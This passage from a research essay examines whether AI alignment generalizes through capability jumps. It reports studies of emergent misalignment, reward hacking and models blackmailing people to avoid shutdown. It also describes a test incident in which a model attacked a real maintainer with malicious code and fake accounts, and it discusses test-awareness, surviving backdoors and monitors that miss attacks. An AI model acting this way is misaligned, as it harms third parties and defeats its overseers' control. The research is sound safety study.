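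He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. He is more skeptical of interpretability than of training on feedback, because image-processing networks and language models need different interpretability tools. Soares expects nearly everything to break, but he is more skeptical of training on feedback than of interpretability.

Pope does not report testing his expectation about the 88 pairs, but he proposes choosing a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Even if researchers tested every pair and found no failures, the result would mainly be evidence about advances of the same kind. With 88 independent trials and no failures, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3.4 percent of similar pairs fail. The pairs are not independent, though, and a jump would by definition be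 unlike the advances on the list. A commenter made this objection and added that techniques are likely to be more fragile when more of the system changes at once.

The evidence also bears on premise 4 more than on premise 3. Developers apply their alignment techniques again to each better model. Pope's list suggests that this repeated training works, which is evidence against the claim that the techniques stop working. It does not show that aims instilled in a system last while that same system becomes much more capable, because developers did not rely on this in these cases. A system that learns autonomously might become much more capable between rounds of alignment training.

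Pope thinks a model's values come mostly from its data, so changing the architecture should affect them little. But he too sees some risk that a model that keeps refining its own training data will drift away from human values. He finds the direct effect of training reassuring, because rewarding an action makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. He is less sure about the indirect effects of training each model on the output of the one before. He still considers the risk manageable, partly because developers can study it in existing systems.

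### Letting the model preserve its own goals

If alignment techniques may fail during a jump in capabilities, developers could try to align the model beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind outlined such a plan. Developers would look for a model that has good goals and can reason about them, and the model would then protect those goals through the jump. ELK and interpretability could stop working during the jump without ruining the plan, because developers would no longer rely on them.

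The order of events matters. A model should acquire good goals before it acquires situational awareness. If it learns how its developers train it while its goals are still bad, it has a reason to pretend to be aligned. The search for a suitable model follows these rules:

| What developers find | What they do |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness without goals | Start the search again |
| Bad goals or early signs of deception | Start the search again |
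| An approaching jump in a model without good goals | Start the search again |
| Good goals without situational awareness | Train the model to be situationally aware |

Krakovna and colleagues give several reasons why the search might fail. Current interpretability tools work at too low a level to identify complicated goals, and there may be many more ways for a model to be deceptive than to be aligned. If aligned models are rare, even good tests can accept more misaligned models than aligned ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 is aligned, and the tests pass every aligned candidate and 2 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 aligned and 198 misaligned ones would pass, so about two-thirds of the accepted models would be misaligned. To get that share below 10 percent, the tests could pass only about one misaligned candidate in 1,000.

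If the search succeeds, the model has a reason to protect its goals, since a future version of itself with different goals would not pursue the present ones. But it must also be able to protect them. Human values survived the development of language and writing, but that may be because relationships and social status remained useful rather than because anyone deliberately preserved those values. The model would need to understand its own goals before its general abilities increased sharply. Krakovna and colleagues think this is plausible, because predicting a change in oneself is easier than planning well. Many people who aren't especially good planners can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A model that foresaw a harmful change in its goals might decline to go through the jump in capabilities.

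The most serious objection came from a commenter who granted that a capable model could preserve its goals, but worried that the same goals would lead to different behavior in new situations. A system that has learned g instead of f can preserve g perfectly and still answer 10 when given a 4. Preservation then makes the problem worse, because the system has the same reason to protect a slightly wrong goal from its developers as to protect a good one from accidental change. The plan therefore needs the search to find goals that are right in situations nobody has tested.

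Krakovna agreed that generalization is a significant challenge and counted it as part of preserving a goal. She argued that a model sufficiently committed to helping people would want their feedback when its concepts changed, and would ask them how its goals should apply. Such a model would do for its own goals what Armstrong's classifier does for images. Another commenter suggested that a trading system built to make money could be safe if it realized that its developers had wanted money only as a means to satisfy people's preferences. But the system would also need some reason to care what the money was for. Humans, for example, understand what natural selection favored but feel no obligation to pursue it.

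A wish to defer to people would supply the reason. It might also be easier to instill than a full set of human values, because even a rough version would lead the system to stop and ask. Soares accepts that deference is a simpler target, but says developers would still not know how to aim a system at it or how to check the system's aim after a jump in capabilities. Deference also includes accepting shutdown, which Yudkowsky's arithmetic comparison suggests would be the hardest behavior to preserve.

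## What experiments show about how alignment training generalizes

Researchers can test a modest version of premise 3 by training a system in one setting and observing what it does in another. If its skills carry over but the intended aims do not, its alignment did not generalize as well as its capabilities, at least for that change of setting. In most of these experiments, the system is no more capable in the new setting than in the old one, so they are only indirect evidence about a capability jump.

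### The coin at the end of the level

The first demonstrations came from simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points by touching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

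An agent that misses the coin might also just be confused. To tell the two failures apart, the researchers compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. Either it is pursuing some reward R, or it is a mere device following a rule that serves no goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), where p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ given R) × P(R)

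The sum runs over the rewards the agent might be pursuing. The same calculation shows which goal fits best. Suppose an agent whose goal is to go right would take a path past the coin to the far wall with probability 0.2, and an agent whose goal is to get the coin would take it with probability 0.001. If the two goals seemed equally likely before the agent took that path, the first is now 200 times as likely as the second.

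Agents failed in similar ways in other games. One learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Another earned points by opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

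Fairly small changes to the training reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it, even though an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2 percent of its training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. The maze agents, by contrast, kept heading for a familiar location until the training goals covered quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal without receiving any reward in the new levels, though it could keep learning from what it saw there.

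CoinRun shows that a skill can carry over when the intended goal does not. This happened because the training data was ambiguous, as with f and g, not because the agent became more capable. The remedy worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate and because missing a coin does no harm. Yudkowsky worries about cases where developers could separate the goals only by giving a system a real opportunity to do something disastrous.

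### Bad behavior that spreads

Language models can learn much more from training than the examples contain. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

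The measured rate of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20 percent came from eight questions the researchers chose afterward because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. The copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about taking a gun and going after the person. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and across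 all the models the severity of the effect correlated with size (r = 0.67). An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion weights had found a negative correlation, though it was not statistically significant. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early would have avoided the effect and kept at least 90 percent of the skill being taught.

Researchers can also predict limits on this spread. Before training models on harmful data, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was from its average activity on that data. After the training, another language model rated how evil the answers were. Answers tended to be less evil the farther the question had been from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the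 training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same. The ratings are a rough measure, since they correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings.

Training data can cause the effect without containing anything harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on incorrect solutions to math word problems, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When trained on the mildest errors, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent for the worst errors. The model still gave the true answers higher probability on multiple-choice questions, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from training a model to assert what it does not believe.

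Developers could accidentally make a model misaligned when they update its knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two methods on each of 12 false facts, telling the model to assert the fact or describing a world in which it was true. Telling the model to assert the fact produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12. A content filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of the data in any dataset, so it would not have warned developers.

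Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed considerably in how they misbehaved.

These experiments support part of premise 3, because they show that developers can damage a model's behavior in many areas while trying to change it in one. They also count against the view that a model's values are a long list of separate habits. Flawed code, violent advice and contempt for people have little in common except that a bad person might produce all three. If a network represents a trait that general, and training can make it worse, other training might improve it.

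### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of models that learned to do this on coding tasks in the company's production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

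This result is closer to the situation in premise 3 than the CoinRun or insecure code results are, because ordinary capability training with a flawed reward damaged alignment on tasks far from programming.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions contained hints about both tricks. Training was short, but in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. The researchers then put it in fictional scenarios where it could, for example, use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. Misalignment rose in the runs where the model had learned to cheat and stayed level in the others.

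Changing the training prompt prevented this. In some runs, the prompt stated that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model cheated just as much but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, had also been the most effective remedy Anthropic tested. A model seems to learn something different from breaking a rule than from doing the same thing with permission. However, Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated the Anthropic study in 2026, found no measurable benefit from the technique.

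Remedies can also hide the problem. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation prompting, diluting the bad data, and later training on good data can each make a model pass general tests while it still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the original training.

Jose and Stastny next tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in training tasks. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores together, so chance alone would produce this result less than 1 percent of the time.

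The documents had more predictable effects when they taught the model a new association. When they linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. The documents failed to break the existing association between cheating and being bad. The model's stated beliefs poorly predicted how later training would change it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to instill good aims early and rely on them afterward.

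### Good behavior that spreads

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved harmfully in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traced this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its harmlessness training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not cover models that act on their own.

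Claude 4 is therefore a small real example of premise 3. The model had learned to use tools and carry out tasks, but its good behavior in conversation had not fully generalized to that work. Anthropic fixed this with broader training of the same general kind, which bears on premise 4.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several alignment training methods on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

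| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

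Examples of the right action helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. This data was the least similar to the test, but it worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice data also mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

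In a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the results, while the model trained on advice did best. A company that trained directly on its own test could therefore get an excellent score and learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Soares warned about this false security, though here it arises without any jump in capabilities.

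Training on text without demonstrations to imitate also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AI behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. In terms of the earlier example, such documents can make a model more likely to learn f than g.

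These results are the best experimental support for the view that alignment can generalize far. Training on a few million words of advice changed how a model acted in situations that looked quite different from that advice. This is hard to explain if models learn only narrow habits from training, and it weakens the asymmetry argument's claim that nothing pulls a system toward the intended aims in new situations. Text about good character in a model's training data may provide some of that pull.

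In these experiments, Anthropic studied its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. The improvements persisted through further reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen tasks for that stage that rewarded harmless behavior. A harder test would be whether good aims survive a long period of training for capabilities alone. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of alignment training done before post-training often did not survive post-training.

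### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

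During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether this mistake explained the attack. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting from the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks. To this summary they added as many as 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

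With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking, including in every run with 16 additions. After they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they had said that doing so would hurt someone. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap.

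Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often took this as a sign that no human was involved, although many human programmers use such files. All of the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training may have favored it because it helps models complete tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

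Mythos 5 could usually judge the attack correctly once it had a little evidence, which is consistent with Millidge's argument about judging and doing. But it did not act on that judgment. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, tests made up mainly of questions will overestimate how well a model behaves on those tasks.

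### Have newer models been better aligned?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Company | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
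| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Across successive generations, the rate of attempted attacks by Anthropic's models rose sharply and then fell almost to zero, while the rate for OpenAI's rose with each model. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged its behavior in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in these exercises Mythos 5 attempted attacks more than seven times as often. Part of that difference may be due to memory limits, since Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more.

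The later improvement is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would justify 95 percent confidence that its true rate in such exercises is below about 1 percent, but it would be much weaker evidence about situations that the model does not take for a test.

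GPT-6 Astra has the reverse problem, because it might have been more careful if it had believed the results it was seeing were real. It stated in 89 percent of its runs that they were fabricated, though its attacks were still outside its instructions.

Anthropic found a smaller improvement when it replayed one of its own security incidents. It reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at concerning rates, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* puts the rate of severely harmful actions at roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5 and 30 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the UK AISI exercises, Mythos 5.1 made an attempt in 0.3 percent of runs. The tests measured different things, but a hundredfold difference for the same model shows that a single rate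 reveals little about its general alignment.

Other evidence points to progress on simpler tests. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models the beginning of a misaligned course of action, as if the models had started it themselves, and recorded how often they declined to continue. The older Claude 3 Haiku declined about 58 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more than 90 percent of the time. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more often than the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet (about 76 percent), which the researchers attribute to Haiku's more recent safety training. However, most models openly acknowledged the earlier misbehavior less than 10 percent of the time.

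Developers repeat alignment training for each new generation of models, often with better methods. Improvements between generations, such as the past advances Pope lists, are therefore more relevant to premise 4 than to premise 3.

### Does alignment get harder as models grow?

Comparing models of different sizes at least separates capability from the date of the training methods. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring, for each kind of risk r, the effort B needed to bring a model of size N up to a fixed safety standard:

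B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

The exponent α matters most. If the effort available grows in proportion to N, alignment gets relatively easier when α is below 1 and relatively harder when it is above 1. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Canale estimates an exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. A model ten times as large would then need about 0.9 times as much effort on false answers and 3 times as much on attitudes, while the available effort would have grown tenfold. Sycophancy had an exponent of about 0.89, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

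A fourth risk was a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Canale planted one in models of five sizes. Further training removed it quickly when the developer knew the trigger, but at four of the five sizes it survived safety training that did not target it. This matters for premise 3 because developers would not have identified the fault that worries Soares either.

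Canale makes no claim about the leading models and gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. If the total effort is a sum of several such terms, measurements on small models will underestimate the exponent for large ones. For example, if the effort is 10 × N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5, the local exponent is about 0.5 near N = 1, 1 at N = 1,000, and close to 1.5 at N = 1,000,000. The slopes for false answers and attitudes did rise toward 1 among the larger models.

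### Changes caused by the system itself

Comparisons between models of different sizes use separate models, each with its own alignment training, whereas premise 3 is about a single system that changes. A few experiments come closer to testing that case.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that repeatedly train on their own output. In one experiment, the researchers generated that output with a fixed cue, the word "Excellent", in the prompt. Most of the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the change was greater in larger ones. For the largest, with 32 billion weights, compliance rose by 64 and 65 percent on two standard tests, almost to the top of the scale. The smallest became slightly more cautious. No one was rewarding bad behavior, so this is a good example of the drift that Pope considered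 possible when models learn from their own data. However, nothing in the experiment shows that any of the models became more capable, so it does not test whether alignment lasts as models become more capable.

In the UK AISI exercises, models gave different reasons when they did not carry out an attack. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A model that holds back because of practical obstacles may behave well only until it becomes capable enough to overcome them.

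Suppose a model is willing to attack in 60 percent of exercises but can carry out the necessary steps in only 10 percent of those, so it attacks in 6 percent overall. If its skill improves until it succeeds in 90 percent of the exercises where it is willing to attack, the overall rate rises to 54 percent, even though its aims haven't changed. Järviniemi and colleagues think a similar effect may partly explain why attacks became more frequent from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

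This would be a gradual version of the failure in the OpenMind story, where the early tests could not distinguish a system that accepts limits from one too weak to resist them. It could happen even if aims stayed the same during a jump in capability and values generalized as well as skills. Developers can look for signs of it in advance, because a model's reasoning may reveal whether it is unwilling to do harm or merely unable. But this approach has a weakness, because a model's reasoning can present a harmful act as harmless, as Mythos 5's often did. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack in one of the company's own incidents.

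## Whether a capability jump can be studied before it happens

None of those experiments took one system through a sudden jump in capability and checked its aims before and after. Whether anyone could do so safely depends on which part of the scenario they want to study. A reader of Soares's original post listed four possible causes: a system learns the wrong goal in training, it tampers with its reward or seeks power, its capabilities jump suddenly, or it learns a great deal between updates to its weights. The reader noted that existing systems learn wrong goals and tamper with rewards, so researchers need not wait for AGI to study those failures. The sudden jump is harder to study. If researchers could produce small jumps on demand, or predict a large one, they could experiment on the event that supposedly makes earlier experiments obsolete.

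### Sudden changes inside a training run

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces theoretical work on abrupt learning to the 1990s. In its example, a perceptron, a very simple network, abruptly becomes able to learn once it has enough training examples per weight.

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing answers to computing them. In the usual experiment, researchers train a small network on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network soon gets every training sum right but fails on the sums the researchers held back. If they keep training it for much longer, its score on the held-back sums suddenly climbs to nearly 100 percent. Neel Nanda and colleagues took such networks apart and found, as *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) recounts, that they work with waves. Each number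 becomes an angle on a circle, and the network combines angles using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

so that a sum that passes 12 comes back around to 1. This machinery grows gradually while the test score is still flat. Researchers can also move the jump by changing how they train the network, in some experiments by a factor of about 100, so they can already produce this small jump on demand.

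Induction heads are components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ana Kowalski" and later "Ana", an induction head raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next. It relies on an earlier component, called a previous-token head, which labels each word with the word before it. The induction head finds the word labeled "Ana", which is "Kowalski", and copies it.

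Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured both components in Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting value, while the induction score was only 0.019. By the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93, and the models' advantage on repeated random text, measured in natural logarithms of probability, had risen from 0.022 to 9.7. An advantage of 9.7 means the typical probability of the right token was about 16,000 times higher.

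Induction heads seem to underlie much of in-context learning. They depend on a previous-token head, which was visible in Pythia before the induction heads appeared. The same order held in two generations of OLMo, another public family of models. In the second generation, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion training tokens, when the models still could not copy.

A model's behavior may also change suddenly. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training only a tiny add-on to a model, and found that the model learned the harmful direction within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behavior changed well after the gradient's size peaked, so a developer could use that peak as a warning.

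Later work casts doubt on that warning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To find sharp turns in the path of the add-on's weights v, they compared the steps on either side of each point t:

cosine of the angle between (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t)

The measure is −1 if the path runs straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. The only sharp turn observed was near step 200, and it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the measure went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse.

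Rao and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion about recovery. The misaligned model seemed to recover after 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further corruption. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Emergent misalignment appeared in their experiments, but they could not reproduce an internal change that reliably predicted it.

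### Tracking a behavior before it appears

In 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda proposed a way to watch for dangerous behavior that a model does not yet show. A researcher writes an example of the behavior, feeds it to models of increasing size, and calculates the behavior's log-likelihood under each model by adding up the log probabilities the model gives to the example's tokens.

Suppose three successive models would give a particular harmful reply with probabilities of one in a billion, one in a million and one in a thousand. Someone who reads 100 replies from each will probably not see it, even from the third model. But the log-likelihood of that reply rises steadily, from −20.7 to −13.8 to −6.9. Perez and Nanda pointed to seven BIG-Bench tasks on which scores had jumped at a certain model size while the log-likelihood of the right answer rose smoothly. They thought the trend could show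 whether a behavior was coming, though not exactly when.

Commenters pointed out that Perez and Nanda had not shown the log-likelihood for tasks on which scores never took off. If those curves rise just as smoothly, a smooth rise does not predict whether scores will take off. They also noted that larger models give higher probabilities to coherent text in general, so a harmful reply may become more likely only because all well-formed replies do. In the results of Wei and colleagues, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together until slightly above 10^22 FLOP, where they separated. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each harmful reply with a harmless one of similar length and style.

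Whether researchers can see a capability developing also depends on the prompt. With the standard prompt, Google's PaLM models did no better than guessing on one BIG-Bench puzzle at any size. When told to reason step by step, their accuracy rose with size from about 45 percent to nearly 100 percent. A researcher who used only the standard prompt would have concluded that there was no improvement to track.

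Another commenter imagined using the method on chimpanzees to judge whether a humanlike leap was near. The estimated probability of a chimpanzee producing algebra would have been practically zero, although a closely related species went on to do it. This is a good objection to measuring only the final behavior. Measuring its precursors can work better. In the Pythia models, for example, previous-token heads had formed while induction was still practically absent. But researchers knew to look for those heads because they had already reverse-engineered networks that could do induction. Nobody has a comparable list of components for concealing one's abilities or breaking into a computer's firmware.

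### Losses that start to move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026) developed a method that researchers can use without knowing the precursor. A new skill affects many examples at once, so the model's losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together while the skill is still forming. For example, if a network is beginning to learn how to carry digits, a training step that improves or worsens its carrying will move its losses on many long additions in the same direction.

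The researcher chooses a fixed set of examples and records the loss on each one over a window of recent training steps. For each pair of examples i and j, the covariance is

C_ij = average over the window of (loss_i − mean loss_i) × (loss_j − mean loss_j)

The table of all these values is the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the fluctuation lies along each independent pattern of movement. If all the eigenvalues are equal, no pattern stands out. If one is much larger than the rest, most of the movement is shared. Two numbers summarize this:

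participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

spectral heat capacity = variance of the eigenvalues

With four examples, the two extremes look like this:

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Spectral heat capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 / 4 = 4 | 0 |
| 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 16 / 13.72 ≈ 1.2 | 2.43 |

The total fluctuation is 4 in both rows, but it is spread over four patterns in the first and nearly all in one in the second. If every eigenvalue in the second row doubled, the participation ratio would stay at about 1.2, but the heat capacity would rise to 9.72. The heat capacity therefore responds both to losses moving together and to larger movements. Hennick and Corlouer use it as their warning signal, and the participation ratio helps show how widely the change is spread.

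The researchers tested the alarm on simplified networks without the usual nonlinear steps, on grokking, on the formation of induction heads and on emergent misalignment. Hennick reports that it worked in essentially all of these settings without any tuning. It also takes little computation, since it needs only the losses on the chosen examples. However, the researchers already knew that a transition would occur in each setting and roughly what it would affect. In a large model, someone has to choose the examples without knowing which skill will emerge. If none of the examples involves that skill, their losses may not reveal the transition. Hennick acknowledges that any method of this kind has this problem.

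Howe criticizes Hennick and Corlouer for not reporting how early their signal gives warning or how often it gives false alarms. Howe had developed a different spectral signal for grokking, which seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, it gave warnings in runs where no jump was coming. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training rather than signs that grokking was near.

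### Why some transitions give no warning

Picture a ball resting in a bowl. If someone nudges it a distance x from the bottom, it rolls back at a speed that depends on the steepness k of the bowl:

x(t) = x(0) × e^(−kt)

With k = 0.5, the displacement shrinks to about a third in 2 units of time. If the bowl gradually flattens until k = 0.05, the same recovery takes 20 units. The effects of random nudges also last longer and build up, so the ball wanders more widely. An observer can measure both changes before the bowl becomes flat and the ball rolls away. Scientists call the slower recovery critical slowing down. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) explains that such signs should precede many kinds of tipping point and look alike across different systems.

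Now suppose that a second, deeper bowl forms beside the first, which stays as steep as before. The ball still recovers from small nudges at the usual speed, so measuring its recovery gives no warning before a large nudge carries it over the edge. Sometimes a small seed of the new state forms first, like an ice crystal in very cold water. An observer may detect the seed, but by then the change has begun.

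Hennick thinks neural networks go through both kinds of transition. A network may drift across a broad, flat region of possible weights until some changes start to reinforce one another, which gives warning. Or training may reach a narrow valley in the loss by chance and quickly follow it down. The losses then begin to move together only once the network has entered the valley, so the warning comes before the new skill appears but after the change that produces it has begun.

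Researchers cannot count on any one sign that a capability jump is approaching. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) finds that networks trained to recognize approaching transitions in simulated physical systems transferred unevenly from one kind of system to another. Transitions in systems with many interacting parts can show much more varied signs than those in a simple system, and the same may be true of a language model, which has billions of weights.

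All these training signals are also limited to the period when gradient descent is changing the network. Soares expects many gains to come from other sources, such as notes a system writes for itself. The weights stay fixed during such gains, so a record of training losses would not reveal them. Researchers would have to track the working system over time instead, for example by repeating a fixed set of tests as its notes accumulate.

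### A forecast with its errors counted

In Howe's own experiments, one warning sign predicted a capability jump well before it happened. Howe trained 30 small language models with the same settings but different random seeds, and they learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which the models formed a previous-token head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on overall loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump had practically begun.

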